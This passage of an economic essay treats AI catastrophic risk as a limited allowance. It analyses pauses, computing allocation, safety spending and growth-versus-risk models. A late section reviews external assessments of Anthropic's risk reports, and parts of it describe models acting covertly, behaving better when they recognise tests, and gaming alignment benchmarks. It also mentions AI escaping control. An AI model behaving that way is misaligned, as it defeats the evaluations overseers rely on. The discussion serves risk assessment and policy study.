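of cumulative hazard per month. At the usual safety share, a month's pause at the start saves 0.117, nearly a quarter of the allowance under a 40 percent limit. The saving shrinks as models become more dangerous, and after month 15.9 a pause adds more risk than it removes. If the company moves its idle research chips to safety, the saving starts at 0.255 and stays positive until month 16.7.

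Bostrom favours a late pause because researchers can learn more from a finished system. Gan tests a mild version of this idea by letting safety research become three times as productive over the takeoff. In other runs, half of the early knowledge is later lost. The table shows the total risk after a 12-month pause in which the research chips are used for safety research.

| Productivity by the end | Early knowledge kept | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
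|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting noticeably lowers the risk only when stronger models improve research and old knowledge fades, and then by just three percentage points. In that case, with a slower takeoff of 36 months, the best time to start is month 26, and waiting until then lowers the risk from 31 to 25 percent.

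These results don't refute Bostrom, who has a more sudden burst of safety progress in mind. The two models also differ on how dangerous a finished system is before launch. Bostrom thinks the main danger comes when developers launch it. In Gan's scenario, the final model carries a state hazard of about 0.60 a month at full speed, so keeping it for a month would use more than the whole 40 percent allowance. A late pause makes sense only if developers can contain the system much better than Gan's scenario assumes.

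A pause can help even when researchers learn nothing from it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, such a pause lasting 12 months lowers the total risk by 4.7 percentage points if it comes at the start, but raises it if it starts after month 12.8. A rule that slows research throughout by reserving minimum shares of chips for customers and safety raises the risk by 5.4 points if safety research achieves nothing. These figures assume that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous, an assumption that may well be wrong.

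### Who should give up the chips

Extra chips for safety research must come from those that serve customers or those used for capability research. Using chips that serve customers leaves the development schedule unchanged. Diverting them from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also lengthens exposure to state hazard and delays better services.

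In the companion paper, Gan examines whether customers or capability research should give up chips for safety research. The answer depends on how chips are used after the takeoff, when capability research no longer needs its share. If most of that share can serve customers straight away, customers gain a lot from finishing on time, so they should give up chips during the takeoff. If customers would get less than 63.5 percent of all chips afterwards, the chips should come from capability research. They should also come from capability research if it uses more than about 64 percent of all chips during the takeoff, because a cut then causes less delay. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers. By that measure, capability research should give up the chips.

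In this model, even a modest sacrifice by customers reduces the risk substantially. If they give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff, and the company uses most of the extra safety chips early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower initial estimate.

The company should use chips for safety research early because safety knowledge becomes less valuable as the remaining hazard shrinks. Meanwhile, a given share of the chips serves customers better as computing power grows and models improve. In Gan's baseline, the ratio of safety chips to customer chips should therefore fall by at least 10 percent a month whenever the company is free to adjust both.

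In growth models such as Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), by contrast, a society shifts towards safety as it grows richer, for the same reason that it spends more on health. Gan's result differs partly because Gan gives services the same weight at every date and assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. These assumptions seem reasonable for 18 months but not for a century.

### How much to spend

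Gan's model sets no price on risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares money spent on safety directly with the value of the lives it might save. In the model, people face a single extinction risk at the end of a period of about ten years and can spend part of their income each year to reduce it. At the best level of spending,

spending / consumption = e × p × v.

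Here e is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent, p is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones bases v on the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life, which is about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1 percent and e = 0.01, spending should be about 1.8 percent of consumption.

The full calculation gives much larger amounts. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. The figure falls to 5.9 percent of GDP if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation. Across 10 million random combinations of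 assumptions, the recommended spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly when the risk is small or hard to reduce.

These shares seem too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income. Jones values the life that remains at the end of the decade at about 120 years of consumption after discounting, so lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about 0.4 years of consumption. The condition appears to count only one year of spending against the benefit, although the spending lasts ten years. Dividing its right side by ten makes the best amount in the baseline zero.

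Large spending is still justified if the risk is higher. With the correction, spending 15.8 percent of GDP is right for a risk of 10 percent, which is at the top of the range of medians from surveys of AI researchers. At a risk of 1 percent, people who also count one future generation should spend about 3 percent of GDP. A society with a binding risk allowance should spend more than Jones's condition implies, because each unit of hazard it avoids also leaves more of the allowance unused, which saves the scarcity rent on that unit.

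In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) present an earlier model of when to spend rather than how much. They tentatively conclude that funders who want to make advanced AI safer should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimate that the actual rate is at most 3 percent.

Governments may be unwilling to spend as much as is optimal in such models. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on Jones, examines US spending to stop asteroids. Like an AI catastrophe, an asteroid could kill everyone, and a country that prevents it also protects every other country. On a generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion to halve the risk. By Chevalier's rough calculation, this values an American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's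 approach implies for the same ten-year period. Yet in a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of Americans opposed having NASA defend against asteroids.

Chevalier suggests that people may not understand very small probabilities, or may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. The public has even more trouble judging whether a government spends enough on AI risk, since experts disagree so widely about that risk. Other countries can also benefit from American safety research without paying for it. When Chevalier wrote in September 2025, Congress and the President had kept asteroid defence in the 2026 budget but cut spending on AI risk.

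## Growth models in which faster progress lowers total risk

If safety research needs time, a society has a reason to slow down, but slowing down also exposes it to its existing dangerous technology for longer. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this longer exposure to argue for faster progress in successive versions of *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their argument covers all human-made existential risks, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

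Aschenbrenner wrote the first version alone in 2019. In that model, society divides its scientists between raising consumption and improving safety, and moves more of them to safety as people grow richer. Faster growth makes the near future more dangerous but improves humanity's chances in the long run. In an essay the next year, Aschenbrenner wrote that people who get rich sooner also "value life more sooner" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk*, 2020). But the 2019 draft allowed that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

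In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a simpler model to study what happens to total risk if all technology advances faster. In the latest version, released in December 2025 and most recently dated 5 January 2026, they study which growth rate minimizes total risk. They find that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers total risk.

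### Time spent at each level of technology

Suppose all risk is state risk, so that the hazard depends only on the technology a society has. Each level of technology then adds its yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years spent there. If v is the pace, in units of progress per year, one unit takes 1/v years, and

H = ∫ s(A)/v(A) dA,

where s(A) is the state hazard at technology level A.

If the society spends ten years at each of three levels, with hazards of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.002 a year, before reaching a fourth with no hazard, its cumulative hazard is 0.13, a 12 percent risk of catastrophe. At twice the pace the risk is 6 percent, and at half the pace it is 23 percent. Speeding up shortens the dangerous period but brings the most dangerous level forward. This raises the hazard for a while, so people living at the time may well think that speeding up makes them less safe.

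If the society stops at the first level, it never faces the hazard of 0.01, but its cumulative hazard still reaches 0.13 within 130 years and keeps rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to the technology of 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and heavy pollution again. If this happened enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

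The argument has two conditions. A safe level must exist, or catastrophe is certain at any pace. Every later level, including the safe one, must also arrive earlier. If a company releases a level-two system two years early but the later levels arrive no sooner, the only effect is two more years at a risk of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that the argument fails if the peak of the risk curve is high enough. If the second level has a hazard of 0.1 a year instead of 0.01, the total rises to 1.03, a 64 percent risk. Going through twice as fast would still be safer, but a society that stopped at the first level would take 1,030 years to reach the same total. A very high peak is therefore a reason to stop before it, at least for anyone planning less than a thousand years ahead.

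### Richer societies buy more safety

So far nothing explains why technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can buy safety. Technology determines how much people could consume, and the planner lets them consume a share x of it. They give up the rest by banning dangerous methods or paying for protection. The hazard rate is

cA^α x^β,

where c is a constant. Better technology is more dangerous because α is positive. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling the technology level doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and keeps its consumption where it was therefore halves its hazard. This is possible only because β is larger than α.

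The planner compares the welfare from a little more consumption with the harm from a slightly higher hazard. In a poor society, the extra consumption matters more, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. As the society grows richer, safety becomes more valuable relative to consumption, as health does. Eventually the planner begins to spend on safety, and if γ is high enough, the hazard starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar curves that economists have proposed for inequality and pollution in growing economies.

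Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Once the planner is spending on safety, the welfare from 1 percent more consumption must stay proportional to the hazard times the value of the future. If γ is above 1, that value is bounded while the welfare from another 1 percent shrinks towards zero, so the hazard must shrink too. It falls exponentially, so its total over all time is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only as 1/t, which is too slow for the total to stay finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level.

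Faster growth lowers total risk in two ways when γ is above 1. Society spends less time at each dangerous level, and the prospect of a better future makes the planner stricter even before the growth arrives. When γ is below 1, catastrophe is certain in the end, and faster growth can bring it sooner.

The 2024 version includes a simulation in which technology grows 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 2 percent and γ = 1.5. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, a figure Stern has used, peaks at just under 0.2 percent around the middle of this century, and then declines. Humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would let humanity skip a cumulative hazard of 0.011 and raise its chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

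This gain is small for such a large leap, but it could hardly be bigger, because ten years at a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year carry a total risk of only about 1 percent.

The simulation is also a poor guide for a society with a fixed risk limit. By a rough calculation from its parameters, the growing society would exceed a 10 percent limit after about 70 years, while one whose technology stood still at today's level would exceed it after about 100. Growth would lead to less total risk only after more than 250 years, so someone who cares mainly about the next century has no safety reason to choose it in this model.

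Some of the planner's behaviour is hard to believe. It spends nothing on existential safety until the hazard peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this is unappealing, and they could remove it with a small change to the hazard function. A century later, the planner is giving up roughly 70 percent of potential consumption. People would still consume about twice as much as when the sacrifices began, but no government has ever persuaded people to give up anything close to that share for safety.

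Growth must also stay fast. With these parameters, catastrophe is certain if technology grows only linearly, or even with the fifth power of time, because the planner then increases safety spending too slowly.

### When each advance is itself the danger

Training a new AI model may be dangerous in itself, however safe the previous one was. Jones's *Life and Growth* models this kind of transition risk as Russian roulette, in which every new idea carries some chance of disaster. The pace of discovery doesn't affect the total risk in this model. Only stopping discovery lowers it, and the planner eventually stops if γ is above 1.

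Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the yearly hazard proportional to v^ζ, where ζ measures how sharply the hazard rises with the pace. Each unit of progress takes 1/v years, so its hazard is proportional to v^(ζ−1). Faster progress therefore lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, doesn't change it if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

A planner who adjusts safety policy can change the result, because a more dangerous year justifies stricter measures. Once the planner is buying safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total as long as

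ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, ζ can be as high as 5. The table uses these values to show how briefly doubling the pace changes the hazard of each unit of progress.

| ζ | Safety policy stays the same | Planner adjusts safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −46% |
| 1 | No change | −43% |
| 2 | +100% | −34% |

The last column depends on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every risky biology experiment under way, so running the experiments at the same time reduces the total monitoring needed. Protective equipment can't be shared this way because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula gives too much weight to shared protection. AI probably needs both kinds. Better defences against hacking would help against many dangerous models,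 but developers must test each model separately, and testing several at once leaves fewer experts for each.

The last column also applies only after the planner has started spending on safety. In the simulation, that happens around 2050, so the threshold for ζ would remain 1 for the next two decades.

### The pace that uses the least allowance

State risk is a reason to go faster, and transition risk that rises more than proportionally with speed is a reason to go slower. When both are present, the growth rate with the lowest total risk can be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive", according to the latest version, as quoted in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026).

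A simple case, worked out here, shows where that rate lies. Suppose a society faces a state hazard of s a year and a transition hazard of kv² a year, so that doubling the pace quadruples the transition hazard. The hazard per unit of progress is

h = s/v + kv.

The first part falls with speed and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

v = √(s/k).

With s = 0.01 and k = 0.0025, the best pace is two units a year. The table shows how much progress a 10 percent limit, or 0.105 of cumulative hazard, would allow at different paces.

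| Units of progress per year | Hazard per year | Hazard per unit of progress | Progress within the limit | Limit reached after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.0213 | 5.0 units | 9.9 years |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.0125 | 8.4 units | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.0100 | 10.5 units | 5.3 years |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.0125 | 8.4 units | 2.1 years |
| 8 | 0.170 | 0.0213 | 5.0 units | 0.6 years |

Going at half or double the best pace means 25 percent more risk per unit of progress, which can decide whether the society ever reaches safety. If it takes ten units of progress to reach a technology with no state hazard, the society can get there within the risk limit only at a pace between about 1.4 and 2.8 units a year.

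A regulator who looked only at the hazard per year would always prefer the slowest pace, since the yearly hazard in the table rises with pace. For the same reason, a cap on monthly risk can push a society below the pace with the lowest total risk, where slowing down further uses more of the allowance for the same progress.

The best pace is very sensitive to how the transition hazard rises with speed. If it is kv^ζ a year with ζ above 1, the formula becomes

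v = (s/((ζ − 1)k))^(1/ζ).

With the same s and k, the best pace is 1.3 units a year if ζ is 3, and 12 units a year if ζ is 1.2. If ζ is 1 or less, a faster pace is always safer. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, so a regulator can't yet use the formula to decide how fast to go.

If the state hazard s were a hundred times smaller, the best pace would be ten times slower. The simulation's 0.1 percent a year includes the danger from nuclear weapons, but only the danger from AI systems counts against an AI risk allowance. If present AI systems are fairly safe to keep running, the danger from them gives little reason to hurry. AI might help prevent a nuclear war, which would be a benefit of progress, possibly a very large one, but it would not save any of the AI allowance.

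As models become more capable, s will probably rise. A higher s favours a faster pace at the dangerous levels only if k rises by a smaller factor. If both grow tenfold, the best pace doesn't change.

### A stock that leaks

State risk uses up the allowance over time, at a rate that doesn't depend on how much is left. If the state hazard s is constant and the dangerous period lasts T years, only R − sT of the total allowance R is left for progress. A 10 percent risk limit makes R about 0.105, so with a state hazard of 0.001 a year, a 50-year plan has 0.055 left for progress and a 100-year plan has 0.005.

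The leak also gives a society with a discount rate of zero a best plan, which the basic model lacked. If benefits are again proportional to the square root of each year's risk, the total benefit over T years is

√(T(R − sT)),

which is largest when

T = R/(2s).

In the example, the society should spread its spending over 53 years, even though half the allowance will be lost. If the state hazard were 0.01 a year, the society should finish spending in about five years. Both plans assume that the society can shut down its dangerous systems at the end.

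The Hotelling rule still holds when there is a state hazard that doesn't depend on the pace of progress. A unit of allowance has the same present value whenever the society uses it, so the rent still rises at the discount rate. But projects that shorten the dangerous period earn a credit. At the earlier starting rent of $46 billion per 0.001 of hazard, ending a state hazard of 0.001 a year one year sooner is worth about $46 billion. A regulator who charged AI projects for the risk they add without crediting them for the risk they end would reject some projects that save allowance overall.

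### Safety that comes only with the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which speed is disastrous. Technology makes the world more dangerous, while policies and tools for safety improve with time alone. The hazard rate is proportional to

A/(1 + t)²,

and technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k. (This k is a growth exponent and has nothing to do with transition risk.) The total hazard is then the starting hazard divided by 1 − k, as long as k is below 1. The table assumes a starting hazard of 0.05 a year.

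| Growth exponent k | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (technology stands still) | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 39% |
| 1 or more | No limit | 100% |

In this example stagnation is the safest choice, the opposite of the result in the state-risk model. The results differ only because technological progress brings safety in the state-risk model, so faster progress brings it sooner. Here the timing of safety doesn't depend on technological progress, and going faster only means that people have more dangerous technology before safety arrives.

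AI safety probably comes from both technical progress and the passage of time. Some research needs stronger models, and faster progress would provide them sooner. But legislatures need time to pass laws, and countries need time to negotiate treaties and learn to verify them, and better models don't speed this up much. Earlier results in which the hazard per unit of progress fell at a fixed yearly rate often favoured delay because they assumed that safety depends on time alone.

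2PM's commentary concludes that pausing "merely increases exposure time", which would be true only if people learned nothing useful during the pause and avoided no later danger by stopping.

### Would richer people really buy safety?

David Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is the best argument for a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety, but finds it unconvincing. According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that consumption creates the risk in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. If so, the model gives little reason to expect that richer people will reduce them.

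Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model is robust to this criticism. It does let technology raise the hazard directly, even if consumption stays the same. One can also reply to Thorstad that a dangerous idea usually does harm only once someone builds it, and a society can choose not to build it and forgo the benefits.

But the new model still assumes that β is larger than α, so a society can always more than offset the growing danger by spending its economic gains on protection. Suppose instead that α is 2 and β is 1.5. If the society doubles its technology and spends all the gains on safety, its hazard still rises by 41 percent. Survival then requires consumption to fall towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way for civilisation to end. For AI, assuming that β exceeds α means assuming that enough money and restraint can keep ever more capable systems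 under control. Thorstad's doubt applies to this assumption as much as it did to the old model.

The planner must also choose well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that governments do far less about existential risk than even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. Wealth alone may not fix this. In a comment quoted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, Shulman points out that fear of conquest can lead countries to spend money on dangerous technology no matter how much their people consume. A very rich country that fears a rival may therefore build dangerous weapons even if it values its citizens' lives highly.

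This pattern is too familiar from the nuclear age to dismiss. It weakens the argument for general acceleration more than the argument about state risk, because state risk accumulates with time spent at a dangerous level whether or not policy is good, while growth making the next level safer depends on governments behaving roughly like the planner.

### Slowing some technologies and not others

The result that faster progress lowers risk applies to technology as a whole. As Gan notes, the model treats technology as one-dimensional, so a society can choose how fast technology advances but not which technologies to advance. Real governments can slow one technology while speeding up another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace.

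A small example shows how much the order of discoveries can matter. Suppose a society will make five dangerous advances, each doubling its state hazard, and five protective ones, each halving it. It makes one advance at the start of each year, and the hazard before the first advance is 0.001 a year.

| Order of advances | Cumulative hazard over ten years | The same at double speed |
|---|---|---|
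| Dangerous ones first | 0.093 | 0.047 |
| Alternating, dangerous one first | 0.015 | 0.0075 |
| Protective ones first | 0.0029 | 0.0015 |

Doubling the speed halves total risk in every row, as the state-risk model predicts. Making the protective advances first cuts it by a factor of 32. So if a government can delay the dangerous advances until protection is ready, it should usually accept some loss of speed in exchange. It can't always delay them, because researchers may need to study a dangerous model before they can learn how to protect against it. Even then, alternating dangerous and protective advances is far safer than leaving all the protective ones until last.

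Markets alone are unlikely to produce the safer order. *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture that sets dangerous capability against defensive capacity, argues that companies and countries profit directly from new capabilities, while much of the benefit of better defences goes to rivals and future generations. It therefore recommends acting on both capability and defence. Against bioterrorism, for example, governments can slow the growth of dangerous capability by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and strengthen defence by building disease surveillance and flexible vaccine platforms.

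For AI, the closest equivalent is to move computing power from capability research to safety research. Gan compares several rules for doing so in ten versions of the safety technology, which differ in, for example, how long knowledge stays useful. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research reduced the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause devoted to safety research reduced it by 21 to 68. Making companies do their research with older models was less reliable because it mostly adds time near the end of the takeoff, when the models are most dangerous to keep running. Its effect ranged from a 12-point rise in risk to a 36-point fall.

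## When nobody knows how much of the allowance is left

A society needs to know how much of its allowance is left, whatever rule it uses to divide up computing power. It may not know the size of the allowance, for instance because a new parliament will set the limit in two years. It may also not know how much it has already used, because assessors may have misjudged past models.

Under the charging rule used so far, a society must revise its past charges if assessors missed evidence they should have had, but not just because a step turned out more dangerous than an honest estimate suggested. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes such a case, in which Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests, and retroactively worsened its rating for one kind of chemical and biological risk.

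Errors about past use do more damage than uncertainty about the size of the allowance. Suppose a society with a 40 percent limit, or 0.511 of cumulative hazard, has recorded 0.20 as used. If the limit could be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent, the amount left is between 0.157 and 0.493, a threefold range. Now suppose the limit is certain, but the assessors' figures may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The same assessors will judge the next steps, so their error affects those too. On their scale, the society can add as little as 0.056 or as much as 0.82 before it reaches the limit, a fifteenfold range.

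### Why a shortage counts for more than a surplus

Take a society that plans for two periods, doesn't discount, and gets benefits proportional to the logarithm of each period's risk (η = 1). If it knows that 0.15 is left, it spends 0.075 in each period. Now suppose parliament will set the remainder at 0.10 or 0.20 after the first period, with equal chances. The average is still 0.15, but the society should now choose its first spending r so that

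1/r = ½ × 1/(0.10 − r) + ½ × 1/(0.20 − r).

The left side is the benefit of one more unit of risk now, and the right side is the average benefit of saving it. The solution is r ≈ 0.061, about a fifth less than before.

If the society had spent 0.075 anyway, it would have 0.025 or 0.125 left. The last unit would be worth 40 in the first case and 8 in the second, an average of 24, compared with 13 for the last unit spent in the first period. It should therefore have saved more. A shortfall raises the value of the last unit by much more than a surplus of the same size lowers it.

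This kind of precaution depends on how the marginal benefit falls. The best amount to spend first is 0.0635 with η = 0.5 and 0.0575 with η = 2. If the marginal benefit fell in a straight line, a shortage would raise it as much as a surplus lowered it, and the society should first spend 0.075, the same as it would without uncertainty. If the marginal benefit fell more and more steeply, uncertainty would be a reason to spend more at the start.

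Hoel (1978), in *Resource Extraction, Uncertainty, and Learning*, finds a second reason to go slowly. The model is a mine with an upper deposit of known size and a lower one of unknown size. The owner must finish the upper deposit first, and only then learns how much the lower one holds. Greater uncertainty about the lower deposit always slows the use of the upper one, even when marginal benefits fall in a straight line. Because benefits diminish, a deposit of uncertain size is worth less on average than one of known size with the same expected amount, so the owner has less reason to reach it quickly.

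But uncertainty about the cost of extracting the lower deposit speeds up the use of the upper one. The owner will extract faster if the cost turns out low and more slowly if it turns out high, so a cost below the average helps more than a cost equally far above it hurts. Hoel notes that this also holds for an unlimited backstop. A society that is unsure what safe AI methods will cost should therefore use its allowance somewhat faster than one that knows they will cost the average amount. In this model, uncertainty affects the first stage only through the expected value of what lies ahead.

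The economists Dasgupta and Stiglitz find that uncertainty about when a substitute will arrive speeds early use of a small stock and slows early use of a large one. A plausible explanation is that the owner of a small stock, who would have to stretch it to a known date, now has a chance of getting the substitute sooner, while the owner of a large stock, who would have had enough to reach a known date, now has to worry that the substitute will come late.

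### A cake of unknown size

In these examples the planner learns how much is left in time to adjust. In 1976 the economist Murray Kemp asked what a planner should do if it can find out only by running out. *Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown Size* (Kemp and Long, 2007) credits him with posing this problem first, and it became known as eating a cake of unknown size. In *The Optimal Exploitation of an Unknown Reserve* (Loury, 1978), the planner starts with a probability for every possible size and learns only from how much it has eaten so far. If it has eaten 50 grams and some cake is left, it knows the cake was larger than 50 grams.

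The planner maximises the usual discounted benefits, except that it weights each year's benefit by the probability that the stock is larger than everything planned up to then. For η below 1, a formula from Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, implies that spending should change at a yearly rate of

q/(1 − η) − ρ/η,

where q is the chance per year of running out at the current pace. With a known stock only the second term remains, and spending falls at ρ/η as before. The chance of running out makes spending fall more slowly, or even rise, because a planner who starts modestly is more likely to still have something later.

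Loury and Richard Gilbert found that spending should stay constant if the size of the allowance follows an exponential distribution, which means that the next unit is equally likely to be the last however much the planner has already used. With ρ = 3 percent, η = 0.5 and an expected allowance of 0.105, the planner uses 0.0032 a year until nothing is left. A planner who knew the allowance was exactly 0.105 would start at 0.0063, twice as much, but cut spending by 6 percent a year. After about 12 years, the planner who doesn't know the size takes more risk per year than the one who does. Kumar shows that, for benefits of this kind, uncertainty slows use for at most an initial phase, as long as the chance that the next unit is the last moves in only one direction as the allowance is used.

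That direction also determines whether spending eventually rises or falls. If the stock has a known maximum, the chance that the next unit is the last grows as the planner nears that maximum, and spending should decline. If instead each unit used leads the planner to raise its estimate of the stock, spending should eventually rise.

AI companies are in a similar position if a government will halt development once total risk reaches a limit it hasn't announced. A company that takes each step that doesn't trigger a halt as a sign that the limit is high has a reason to speed up. Society itself can't learn how much of the allowance is left by using it up, because nothing visibly changes when it runs out.

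The model also implies extreme caution when benefits diminish quickly. In the exponential case, the planner's initial spending is a fraction 1 − η of what it would be with a known stock, so it is a tenth at η = 0.9 and approaches zero as η approaches 1. Kumar excludes logarithmic benefits by assuming that a year without spending is worth zero. With logarithmic benefits, such a year is infinitely bad, so the planner may spend only what is certain to be there, and the exponential distribution guarantees nothing. An infinite loss is implausible for AI, because a society that stops taking AI risks still has everything else it enjoys.

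### Thresholds nobody can see

The unknown limit might instead be a fact about the world, such as a level of capability at which AI systems escape human control. Harry Clarke and William Reed studied a similar problem for pollution in 1994, and Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel did so for coastal groundwater in 1995. If pumping lowers the water table below some unknown level, seawater gets into the aquifer and ruins it.

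With a threshold of this kind, any level already reached without harm is safe, and only going further is dangerous. The best policy may therefore be to stop well before the point one would choose if there were no threshold, or to carry on as if there were none.

A small example, worked out here, has both results. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that no threshold exists, and otherwise it is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten steps. Each step adds 8 percent of today's welfare permanently, and hitting the threshold destroys everything. A society that plans n steps, up to ten, can expect

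(1 − 0.05n)(1 + 0.08n)

times its present welfare. This is highest at four steps, where it is 1.056, and falls to 0.90 at ten. But a society that survives the tenth step knows that there is no threshold, so every later step is free. If 14 or more steps are available in total, going all the way is better than stopping after four. The society then accepts a 50 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 20 percent. With a 10 percent limit on total risk, it would take two steps in either case.

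A few extra steps at the far end change the best policy from stopping early to ignoring the danger, and nobody knows how many steps there are. This makes a fixed limit more attractive, because it doesn't depend on guesses about the far end.

The model also fits AI badly in one respect, because an AI system, unlike the water table, can behave well through months of testing and use before it acts against its developers' intentions. A capability level that has been harmless so far may therefore still carry state risk.

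### What outside assessors could tell about Anthropic

Anthropic's published risk assessments show how well anyone can currently estimate how much of the allowance has been used. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, is low, up from a previous rating of "very low". The argument is a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that existing safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, or better at recognizing when they are being tested, and their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as they get larger.

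METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

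Limited capabilities stop protecting anyone as models improve, so the low risk in July is poor evidence about the hazard of the next step.

METR had raised related doubts in two earlier reviews. In March 2026, when reviewing a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it mainly questioned how sensitive the alignment tests were, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk that AI automates AI research.

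Better access has not resolved these doubts. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

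Other companies face these problems too. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months.

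A favourable result from a weak test should only slightly reduce the risk counted against the allowance. Suppose assessors think a model has a 20 percent chance of carrying a hazard of 0.02 and otherwise carries 0.002, so the average is 0.0056. A low-hazard model passes their test 90 percent of the time. If a high-hazard model passes only 5 percent of the time, a pass lowers the average to 0.0022, but if it passes 60 percent of the time, a pass lowers the average only to 0.0046. A society that took the second test at face value and recorded 0.002 would count less than half of the risk it should.

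Rating risk in words makes it even harder to tell how much of the allowance is left. If "low" could mean anything from 0.1 to 1 percent per half-year (an invented range), a 10 percent allowance would last between 5 and 53 years.

### How much to hold back

A society can guard against such errors in several ways. It can keep a fixed part of the allowance in reserve. It can deduct a pessimistic estimate of each step's risk, such as one it thinks is 90 percent likely to be high enough, or deduct the highest risk that anyone considers possible. It can also deduct its best estimate, with the bad cases averaged in, as in the earlier calculations with uncertain hazards.

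The table compares these rules for a 10 percent limit. It assumes a 60 percent chance that the assessors' figures are right, a 30 percent chance that the true hazard is always twice as high, and a 10 percent chance that it is ten times as high. It also assumes that the society learns nothing more along the way.

| Rule | Total hazard the assessors may record | Risk of catastrophe if they are right | Risk if the truth is ten times worse | Overall risk |
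|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.105 | 10% | 65% | 18% |
| Keep a third in reserve | 0.070 | 7% | 50% | 13% |
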